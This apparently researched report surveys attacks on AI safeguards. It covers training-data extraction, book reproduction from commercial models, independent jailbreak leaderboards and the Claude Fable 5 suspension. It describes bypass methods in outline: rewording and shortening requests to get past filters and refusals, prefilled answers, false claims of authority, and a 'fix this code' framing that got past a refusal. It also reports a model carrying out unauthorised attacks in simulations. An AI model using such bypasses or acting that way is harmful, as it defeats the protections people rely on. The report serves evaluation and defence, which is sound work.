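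GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers tested as ChatGPT, at first seemed much safer. Only 0.02% of the tokens it wrote were part of a copied 50-token passage, compared with 0.85% for a sister model that OpenAI hadn't trained for conversation. But the researchers found an unusual type of request that made the chatbot stop answering conversationally and continue internet text instead. It then reproduced training data about 150 times as often. For $200 in fees, they extracted more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. Of 15,000 outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised details such as phone numbers and email addresses.

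OpenAI kept its training data secret, so the researchers compared ChatGPT's output with nine terabytes of internet text. This automatic check missed some copying: it found 70 of 494 outputs, while a manual web search found 150. The researchers also estimated that they could extract about a gigabyte of text with a larger budget, but that figure depends on ChatGPT behaving like a much smaller open model.

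The researchers then ran the standard test on the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had already revealed. ChatGPT completed 3.5% of them exactly, while the sister model completed 75%. The standard test therefore missed more than 90% of text that the chatbot had certainly memorised. A developer who ran only that test could have truthfully reported a very low rate. That rate would have reflected only how the model behaved when asked normally, but most readers would have concluded that the model held little of its training data.

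Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the attack in August 2023, waited 90 days before publishing, and thanked the company for helping to mitigate it. They advise developers to test the model as it was before chat training, but outsiders usually can't get that version.

### Whole books from open models

Averages can also hide memorisation. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages picked at random from the collection, but nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book.

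Researchers measured how much of each book a model had memorised. They counted text as memorised if it lay in a 50-token passage that the model would produce at least 1% of the time when given the preceding 50 tokens. By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 91% of *Harry Potter* and 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who was suing Meta. An older Llama model of similar size had memorised 25% of *Harry Potter*. Most models had memorised little of most books. In books published after the models' training, the researchers found only copyright notices and popular quotations.

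The researchers then gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of *Harry Potter* and repeatedly fed its output back to it so that it would continue the text. It produced a nearly perfect copy of the 304-page book with no further help except the chapter headings, which the researchers inserted. The full set of experiments on the 200 books took 394 days of GPU time.

Much memorised text is hard to extract. Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* lay in passages to which Llama 3.1 70B gave a higher probability than to anything original in a newer book by the same author. But only 12.3% of the book lay in passages that an attacker could expect to extract word for word within 100,000 attempts. The least likely of the rest would take around 10^21 attempts. It can therefore be true that a model "contains" a book even if no customer could ever read the book that way.

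### Whole books from commercial models

Commercial models have refusals and filters that open models lack. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested whether these would prevent the extraction of 13 books from four such models. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue, and then kept asking for more. If a model refused at the start, they used a simple jailbreak that tries many random variations of a request. These are the results for the first Harry Potter book:

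| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Jailbreak attempts | Cost of the continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | none needed | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | none needed | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 | $1.37 |

Claude also reproduced at least 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, though for most combinations of book and model, the tests extracted 10% or less of the book. They extracted nothing from a novel published in July 2025, too late to be in any of the models' training data.

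The researchers adjusted the settings for each model and mostly reported the best run, so the table doesn't rank the models by how much they memorised. GPT-4.1's figure is 4% because the model refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. The researchers recovered more text when they started afresh at each chapter and retried after refusals, because the model sometimes granted a request it had refused earlier.

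Gemini's output filter sometimes returned an empty answer with a notice about reciting copyrighted material. The researchers largely avoided this by changing the settings and rewording the request. Asking Claude for shorter answers avoided its refusals. The safeguards checked each answer separately, so hundreds of short continuations could add up to a book.

The researchers notified all four developers on 9 September 2025, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By late November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its Claude app, though Ahmed and colleagues don't say that their report was the reason. When the 90-day waiting period ended in December, the method still worked on some of the systems.

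### A dispute about fine-tuning

Some developers let customers fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on their own examples. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into prose, then gave the models summaries of books left out of the fine-tuning. They report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, including unbroken passages of more than 460 words. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text by more than 30 other authors. Gemini's filter blocked some of the answers, including text from *Twilight* and *A Game of Thrones*, which lowered some of its scores.

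In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) argues that the headline percentage is invalid. It pools 100 answers for each excerpt and counts every run of five or more words that matches any part of the book. A model could write "two cups on the table" without memorising anything, especially if the summary had mentioned cups and a table. Cooper wants the same procedure run on books too new to be in the training data. Cooper estimates that generating the text with GPT-4o alone cost at least $11,500, and notes that nobody could put the fragments in order without owning the book.

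Cooper co-wrote the other book studies described here and so isn't a neutral party, but Liu and colleagues' own figures support the main objection. In tests on authors outside the fine-tuning data, the measure covered 48.5% of the average book, but 77% of the covered words lay in runs of fewer than ten words. Only 5.6% lay in runs of 50 or more, which is roughly 3% of the average book. The stronger claim holds for a few books. GPT-4o reproduced 69% of *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words, which are far too long to come from guessing or reassembling a summary. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model recite text it otherwise wouldn't, but 85–90% greatly overstates how much of a typical book it extracts.

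### Extraction tests in court

Cooper published the critique after people involved in current or possible lawsuits asked about citing the fine-tuning study. Lemley and Cooper (2026) report in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that plaintiffs in more than 100 pending cases claim that generative AI infringes copyright. Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the cases.

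Ahmed and colleagues describe two US rulings in 2025 that training can be fair use, a legal exception to copyright. Both judges noted that the authors who sued had no compelling evidence of models reproducing their books. A German court, however, found in a case brought by the music-rights society GEMA that both the text memorised in OpenAI's model and the text it produced could infringe copyright. OpenAI appealed.

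The attacker's effort also matters in court. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (October 2026), Sag argued that the court in the US litigation against OpenAI should look at outputs "under realistic conditions". By that standard, extracting three quarters of a novel for $2.44 without a jailbreak would probably count for more than extracting fragments from a specially trained model. Results also vary so much between books that Cooper and colleagues think claims about memorisation are a poor fit for class actions, which need authors to share the same facts.

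### What the remedies can guarantee

Developers have four main ways to limit extraction, and only some come with a guarantee.

| Remedy | What it can guarantee | What tests can only estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates from the training data | The copies that the program looked for are gone | How much the model still memorises |
| Refusals | Nothing | How much effort it takes to get past them |
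| Output filter | No answer contains an exact copy of a listed text | How often altered or unlisted text gets out |
| Differential privacy | A limit on how much any one training record can affect the model | How much quality the model loses |

Models memorise text more readily if it appears many times in the training data, so removing duplicates should reduce how much can be extracted. Nasr and colleagues compared versions of the open model Pythia trained with and without deduplication and found almost no difference in the total amount of memorised text they could expect to extract. They attribute this to the deduplication method, which was too coarse to catch many repeated passages.

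An output filter's guarantee holds only if every answer passes through it, and anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the filter. The filter also needs a list of protected texts, which is unlikely to include obscure ones such as a gardening club's newsletter.

Differential privacy changes the training itself. The software limits how far each record can shift the model's weights and adds random noise, so that the finished model would have been almost as likely to turn out the same way without that record. Formally, for any possible result,

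P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the record) + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. Suppose the treasurer's phone number has ten random digits, so a model that never saw it has a 1 in 10 billion chance of guessing it. Leaving δ aside, if ε is 1, training on the newsletter can raise that chance to at most 2.7 in 10 billion. If ε is 8, the limit is about 3 in 10 million. Unlike a test result, the limit applies to every attack, including those nobody has invented yet.

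The guarantee of differential privacy depends on correct software, and the noise tends to make the model less capable. The guarantee covers one record at a time, so it weakens with each copy of the same information. If the phone number appears in 20 records and ε is 1, the limit becomes e^20 in 10 billion, or about 5%. Differential privacy therefore protects a number that appears once much better than a novel copied all over the internet.

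## Independent tests that compare developers

Attack success rates from different studies are rarely comparable, so a company choosing an AI model needs a test that runs the same attacks on every candidate. Several independent organisations have published such comparisons, mostly in 2026. Their results agree fairly well on which developers have weak safeguards, but less on which have the strongest.

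### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published one of the most detailed comparisons, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested the leading models of four developers: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. They looked for universal jailbreaks in five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. A jailbreak counted as universal if it got useful harmful answers to at least 75% of the 72 test requests in a domain.

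The researchers began with 67 techniques, mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, for instance inside a fictional document, and 21 support it, such as with a false claim of authority. Another 17 disguise the request's text, and 6 are fixed follow-up messages. An attacker can combine the techniques in more than 100 million ways.

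Timm and colleagues tried 1,500 combinations. A program picked 1,000 at random, and an experienced red teamer assembled the other 500 from techniques that tend to work. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on 8 requests per domain, then on 24 others, and finally on all 72. They dropped a combination from a domain if it worked on fewer than half the requests in either of the first two stages.

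Half the requests state a harmful purpose outright. The other half give no reason and ask for technical details that have little legitimate use. A language model scored every answer on whether it complied, whether it addressed the request, and how much of a checklist of harmful details it contained. An answer had to score well on all three to count.

| | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 guided combinations | Average spending per jailbreak found at random |
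|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The guided set was half the size of the random one, so the counts understate how much the red teamer's experience helped. Guidance raised the success rate about 12-fold against Grok and 26-fold against Gemini. Guided attacks mostly exploited the same weaknesses more effectively, since the domains where they did best were nearly always those where random attacks did best too. Few of the most effective techniques worked alone, and Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, said in the podcast episode *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* from The Cognitive Revolution that many of them were "like social engineering a rather credulous individual".

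For Fable 5 and Sol, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.3% on the share of random combinations that are universal jailbreaks. With more than 100 million combinations, about 300,000 universal jailbreaks could still exist. But an attacker who picked combinations at random would probably need to try hundreds before finding one, if any exist.

The leaderboard includes no harmless requests, so it doesn't measure how often safeguards block them, and a model that refused everything would come first. Fable 5's filters blocked every harmful test request when the researchers sent them without a jailbreak, but Gleave found that the model treated a question about how sake is fermented as a biology risk and passed him to a less capable model.

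### Why biology looks different

Neither Grok 4.5 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro had a universal jailbreak in biology, although both had them in the other four domains. The difference appears to come partly from filters that act before the model responds. When the researchers sent the technical requests without a jailbreak, Gemini's filters blocked 97% of the biology requests and none of those about explosives, cyberattacks, or radiological and nuclear weapons. Grok's filters blocked 81% of the biology requests, 39% of the chemical ones and almost none of the rest. Both companies therefore had a working defence in biology that they had not fully extended to the other domains.

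Gleave's explanation is that developers' early voluntary commitments concentrated on biology, and that safeguards take about a year to refine. Dangerous information is also easier to separate from harmless information in biology than in chemistry. International treaties list chemical weapons by name, and the sensitive part, manufacturing, overlaps heavily with ordinary industry.

The automatic scoring makes the biology result less certain. In a check against human labels for 600 answers, it counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. In biology it missed a third of real successes. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. Ten guided combinations did pass in biology against an older model, Grok 4.3, so the misses may be concentrated among weaker answers. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks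 in biology is weaker evidence than the same result would be for cyberattacks, where the scoring missed only 11% of real successes.

The human-labelled sample contained no successful attacks on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, so it doesn't show how often the scoring would miss such an attack. But this limitation can't account for a gap of 385 to 0.

### How FAR.AI estimates the cost of a jailbreak

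FAR.AI uses two measures of cost. The $58 and $278 in the table are simple averages: what the researchers spent on randomly chosen attacks against a model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated what a thrifty attacker with their software would spend to find and confirm a first one:

1. The attacker picks a combination at random and tries it on 8 requests in a domain.
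2. If it works on at least 4, the attacker tries it on 95 more, to confirm that it works at least 75% of the time. The total of 103 is enough to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% risk of wrongly accepting the weaker one and a 20% risk of missing the stronger one.
3. If it fails at either stage, the attacker moves on to the next combination.
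4. The estimate goes up if the successful combinations are near-copies of each other, because the attacker then has fewer distinct weaknesses to find.

In an invented example, each request costs 5 cents and 10% of combinations pass the first stage. The attacker makes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 requests per combination, which costs about 88 cents. If one combination in 50 is universal, finding one costs about $44. If the successful combinations are so similar that only half count as distinct, the estimate doubles to about $88.

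These are the estimates for the two weaker models:

| | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |

For Fable 5 and Sol, the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak is over $14,200 in every domain. Where the researchers found no universal jailbreak, they assumed the highest success rate consistent with that result, which gives the lowest plausible cost. This minimum is the same in all such cases, so it can't show whether Fable 5 is harder to break than Sol, or than Grok in biology. A larger search that found nothing would have raised the minimum.

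FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), emphasises the gap between $58 and more than $14,000, but this compares an average from one measure with a lower limit from the other. On the thrifty attacker's measure alone, breaking Fable 5 or Sol would cost at least 69 to 139 times as much as breaking Grok, depending on the domain (biology is excluded).

The choice of measure also affects which of Grok's domains looks weakest. The launch statement lists cyberattacks at $24 per jailbreak, the lowest of Grok's domains, but by the second measure they are the most expensive of the four that the researchers broke. That could happen if many of the cyber jailbreaks were variations on one idea. The ranking of the models is more reliable, since it stayed the same when the researchers varied the settings. For example, an attacker who skipped the first stage would need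 to spend at least $719 for Grok and $1,900 for Gemini.

These figures cover only payments for using the models. They leave out the work of building FAR.AI's software and the risk that a developer notices thousands of suspicious requests and closes the account.

### A minimum standard without adaptive attacks

FAR.AI published the results together with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. The standard requires developers to use reasonable, up-to-date defences, so that neither the jailbreaks on FAR.AI's list nor combinations of them that an attacker could easily find reliably get practical help with the weapons or cyberattacks tested. Timm and colleagues write that a model that fails can "readily be jailbroken", but a model that passes isn't necessarily secure.

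The standard leaves out adaptive attacks, which Timm and colleagues call "dynamic". In their tests, even the follow-up messages stay the same whatever the model answers. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the best-protected models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. But an adaptive attack has to query the model repeatedly to improve each prompt, which is practical for a few prompts but not for 1,500 combinations and hundreds of requests. They plan to add adaptive attacks to a later version.

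Using fixed attacks is sensible for a minimum standard, because a model that fails against them needs better safeguards regardless of what an adaptive attacker could do. However, it makes the leaderboard much better at identifying weak safeguards than at confirming strong ones. The retests of published defences showed that a safeguard can score perfectly against fixed attacks and still have serious weaknesses.

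For developers that fall short, Timm and colleagues recommend adding independent filters on requests and answers, and monitoring the model's internal activity and reasoning. Gleave would start by monitoring the reasoning. He says testers can usually jailbreak a model but find it hard to stop it from writing about the harmful task while it works through the request.

Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, objected that the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's security, because some jailbreaks are more serious than others. FAR.AI did not check whether the answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker, so the number of jailbreaks doesn't measure danger. The same attacks failed against two competitors' models, which Shah's objection doesn't explain.

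### Adaptive attacks on Anthropic's models

Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence ran the kind of attack that FAR.AI left out, but only on Anthropic's models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including fraud, misinformation, cyberattacks and child safety. The study initially covered Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and Franco added Fable 5.1 some months later.

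In the strongest attack, an open model without safety training wrote several versions of a request, kept the most promising and rewrote them in response to the target's answers. The study counts each such search as one attempt, however many messages it took. Another attack reworded the request once, using a persuasion technique such as an appeal to authority. A third disguised the request in fixed ways, such as with codes or role-play.

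One automatic scorer flagged possible successes during the attacks. Five judge models from five developers then reviewed the flagged answers, and an answer counted as harmful only if at least four judges agreed. This review removed many false successes. In one set of attacks on Opus 4.8, the judges confirmed only 15.5% of the flagged answers.

| Confirmed successes per attempt | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
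|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One persuasive message | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Both attacks together | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |

Fable 5 withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks but gave 620 harmful answers in this study. The two results are compatible because Franco counted each harmful answer, while FAR.AI counted only techniques that worked on most requests in a domain. Many of Franco's requests also concern less dangerous subjects, which developers guard less closely. The results agree where the methods overlap most, since fixed disguises hardly ever worked on Fable 5 in nearly 47,000 attempts.

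Much of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 under adaptive search came from not replying. It replied to 56% of attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. When they did reply, the two models gave harmful answers at almost the same rate, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. But Fable 5 was much better than Opus 4.8 at resisting persuasion, even when it replied.

Fable 5.1, the newest model, did worst overall. Part of the difference may come from Franco's use of a newer attacking model against it. The scorer that flagged possible successes in the adaptive search had also changed, and the five judges saw only what it flagged. The gap between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 was widest for persuasion, where the success rate against Fable 5.1 was about 18 times as high. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation, where attacks succeeded 45.6% of the time, whereas Opus 4.8 was weaker on technical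 subjects such as ransomware. A customer's best choice could therefore depend on which misuse they most need to prevent.

### Gray Swan's misuse benchmarks

Gray Swan keeps the most current public comparison, with results for 54 models on chemical weapons and the same number on biological weapons. The attacks include both single messages and longer conversations, and the company draws on its public contests for new ones. Each score is the chance that one attempt breaks the model's safeguards. These are the results for three models it added in November 2026:

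| | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Neon's safeguards failed about four times as often as Astra's in chemistry and about twice as often in biology. All three models did worse in biology, the domain best protected in FAR.AI's tests. Gray Swan uses different requests and counts single breaks, so its biology requests may be harder to defend against. The results are still a reason not to assume biology is the best protected domain for every model.

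These are rates per attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 24 would have an even chance of breaking Astra's biological safeguards at least once.

Because Gray Swan keeps its test requests private, outsiders can't check whether they are actually harmful. Some of the developers it ranks are also its customers. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers results "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". The company has a public independence policy, and it published Neon's weaker scores even though Google DeepMind sponsored its October contest. FAR.AI also has ties to developers. According to its *model evaluation* page, it has helped several of them improve their safeguards, leads a group building weapons tests for the EU's AI Office, and works with the UK AI Security Institute. These ties don't show that the results are biased,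 but they are a reason to value agreement between testers with different customers.

### Tests by government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 leading AI systems since November 2023, using access that developers give voluntarily. Davies, who works at the institute, says its testers act as attackers, report the weaknesses they find and help fix them, as they did with OpenAI on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and with Anthropic on its Constitutional Classifiers. This arrangement gives the testers time and technical help that outside researchers often lack, but the public learns less from the results.

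The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives the fullest account. The Institute's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system, and the answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The report also explains the rise from ten minutes to seven hours that Davies had described. In the first of the two tests, both on biological misuse, an expert found and used a publicly known weakness. In the second, on a system released six months later, the expert had to invent a new attack.

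The institute doesn't name the two systems or say that they came from the same developer, so the 40-fold increase does not measure one company's progress. It also found that simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent systems. Protection also varied by subject. Davies gives times of about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

Gleave more recently estimated that a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. If the estimates are roughly comparable, the best safeguards improved a great deal between 2024 and 2026. But different teams made the estimates, and neither Gleave nor the institute suggests that these models can't be broken.

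The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST. In late 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it worked with the British institute to test an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Both institutes later attacked versions of Anthropic's classifiers, and government testers examined Fable 5 during its suspension, which the next section covers. In July 2026 the two institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. It compared the model's hacking ability with that of leading American models, a comparison that does not measure how well Kimi K3's safeguards prevent misuse.

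By late October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute had listed no second edition of its trends report and no test of misuse safeguards on the models released since September. It had tested GPT-6 Astra's own conduct, and found that in simulations the model carried out unauthorised attacks through software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The public therefore has to rely mainly on developers and organisations such as Gray Swan for evidence about misuse safeguards on the newest models.

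### Where the rankings agree

OpenAI and Anthropic did better than Google and SpaceXAI in most of the comparisons that include the relevant models. FAR.AI found this pattern for universal jailbreaks. In Conley and Chang's conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 resisted attacks much better than Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast. OpenAI also did better than Google in Gray Swan's November figures. Because the requests, attacks and judges all differed, a flaw in any one test is unlikely to explain the pattern. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite is an exception, as it had the lowest attack success rate of all in Conley and Chang's conversations. FAR.AI did not test any Amazon model.

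The order at the top is much less clear, because FAR.AI's attacks didn't show whether Fable 5 or Sol was more secure, and Franco tested only Anthropic's models. A developer's newest model isn't necessarily its most secure. Franco found that Fable 5.1 wasn't the most secure of the Anthropic models it tested, and FAR.AI found more universal jailbreaks at random in Grok 4.5 than in Grok 4.3.

The UK institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort each company puts into its safeguards. It found that general ability, measured by scores on a difficult science test, accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attacks from a Gray Swan contest. Gleave describes reporting similar universal jailbreaks to two developers. One treated the report as a top priority, and the other said that it was "not on our roadmap".

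Safeguards can also change after a test. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, repeatedly sends models from ten developers the same 542 biology prompts, some dangerous and some harmless. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows mostly stable results between early October and early November, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. This shows that a model's safeguards can change while its name stays the same, so a ranking of developers may be out of date within months. The test doesn't measure resistance to attack, because the prompts include no jailbreaks.

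### What open weights change

FAR.AI left open-weight models off the first leaderboard while it works out a fair standard for them. It had already tested one in May 2026. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, first sent DeepSeek-V4-Pro harmful requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism without any disguise, and it refused them all. They then tried three jailbreaks, which succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain:

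| Method | Success rate | Attacker's time |
|---|---|---|
| A public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model, unchanged | 100% | 15 minutes |
| A false claim of special authority | 99.6% | 45 minutes |
| Text planted at the start of the model's own answer | 99.6% | 150 minutes |

The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and programming. FAR.AI used a jailbroken copy to write many of the harmful requests for its leaderboard.

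The 98% to 100% is the share of requests answered when chosen jailbreaks were used, while Grok's 77% is the share of combinations that were universal in at least one domain, so the figures aren't comparable. Effort is easier to compare. An attacker needed 15 minutes and an old jailbreak for DeepSeek, whereas 1,500 combinations produced no universal jailbreak against Fable 5 or Sol.

The researchers attacked DeepSeek's model through the company's own service, where the company could still add filters. It can't add them to copies that people have downloaded. The UK institute points out that anyone running such a copy can switch off any filters and cheaply train away the refusals, and that the developer can't fix weaknesses found later. Gleave says that FAR.AI has tested every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one.

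Open-weight models limit what the best closed safeguards can achieve. An attacker who can't break Fable 5 can use a weaker closed model or download an open one, but loses some capability by doing so. The UK institute estimated in 2026 that two open models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Strong safeguards on the leading closed models can keep their newest abilities from most attackers for roughly the length of that lag, which gives defenders time to prepare.

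Developers can protect an open model by leaving dangerous material out of its training data, so that an attacker has less harmful knowledge to unlock. In October 2026 the UK institute reported that this worked well for open models of proteins and did little damage to their other abilities. But the protection may fail if someone later trains the model on the missing material.

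## What happened when a tested safeguard met the public

The release of Claude Fable 5 is the best-documented recent case of tested safeguards being exposed to public use. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 with a long account of how its safeguards had performed against attackers. Three days later, the US government restricted the model because of a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic switched it off. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

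Anthropic offers the same underlying model in two forms. Mythos 5, which lacks the cybersecurity safeguards, goes to vetted organisations that defend important software. Fable 5 is available to everyone, and its classifiers pass requests about hacking to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) shows how much hacking ability the classifiers have to keep from the public. In a test on part of the Firefox browser, with some of its usual defences removed, Mythos 5 wrote a fully working attack in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

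### What the tests found before release

The cybersecurity classifiers, modelled on Anthropic's newer Constitutional Classifiers, flagged 407 of 410 attempts at one hacking benchmark when nobody tried to evade them, though only after 27 turns on average. Several groups then tried to get past them:

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task |
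| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5% of tasks completed, against 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, about five on another | Jailbreaks for several tasks |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |

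None of them found a universal jailbreak, which Anthropic defines here as one that unblocks most or all hacking tasks at once. But about 98% of the bounty attempts were against Opus 4.8, whose safeguards were similar but not identical. Anthropic also notes that bounty participants couldn't automate their attacks through a programming interface or rewind a conversation after a block. Its own automated attacker could rewind, and it completed some tasks, although many were simple.

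Within hours, the British institute's testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer questions about finding and exploiting software flaws, and they were still extending it when Anthropic released the model. The institute warned against treating the time they took as a measure of the safeguards' strength, because they had to adapt their methods to long tasks in a short testing period. Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", but didn't claim they were unbreakable.

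After the government intervened, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reported a total of "thousands of hours" of red teaming by the US government, the British institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff. The statement doesn't break the figure down, and participants in the bounty spent most of their 1,000 hours on Opus 4.8.

### The first claimed bypass

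Shortly after the release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced on X that Fable 5 had been "liberated". According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the hacker described a method that used several AI agents, and posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation.

Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. The method had got the model to continue after it refused, which works on nearly all language models, but had not disabled the separate classifiers that guard against the worst misuse. Anthropic also said that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

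The two sides defined "jailbreak" differently. In the usual broad sense, talking a model out of its refusals can count. Anthropic reserved the word for attacks that get past the core safeguards and give real help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Screenshots can't show whether an attack met that standard, and outsiders had no access to the usage records Anthropic relied on. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) nevertheless said that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days".

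### Amazon's report and the government's order

The finding that prompted the government to act came from researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Most of what the public knows about it comes from Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Anthropic asked to review the researchers' paper. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by Luta Security, the company she runs, Moussouris explains that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the repairs.

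*Fix this code* (Kahn, 2026) points out that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so the repairs also show an attacker where the flaws are. This may be why so much testing before the release hadn't caused similar alarm. Anthropic had given its testers attackers' tasks, such as writing ransomware or breaking into a system, whereas Amazon's researchers asked for something a programmer might ask for every day.

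According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. An official said the government spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told on a 1 p.m. call that it had 90 minutes to do so because of a "national security threat", with no details given. The export controls arrived that evening and barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

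The government has published little of its reasoning, and what is known of it comes mostly from unnamed officials. In *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, Sy and Hudgins interviewed Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar, who said officials feared that users could get around the safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons. One official told Axios that the administration didn't regard other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had been "overly confident" and the order would never have come if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

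The dispute was also political. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Kahn, citing Axios, writes that officials also disliked Anthropic's choice of Moussouris, whom the administration considered a "radical Democrat".

### Was the finding serious?

Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and gave an attacker nothing new. It reported that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws in its tests. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were grounds for recalling a model, no leading developer could release a new model.

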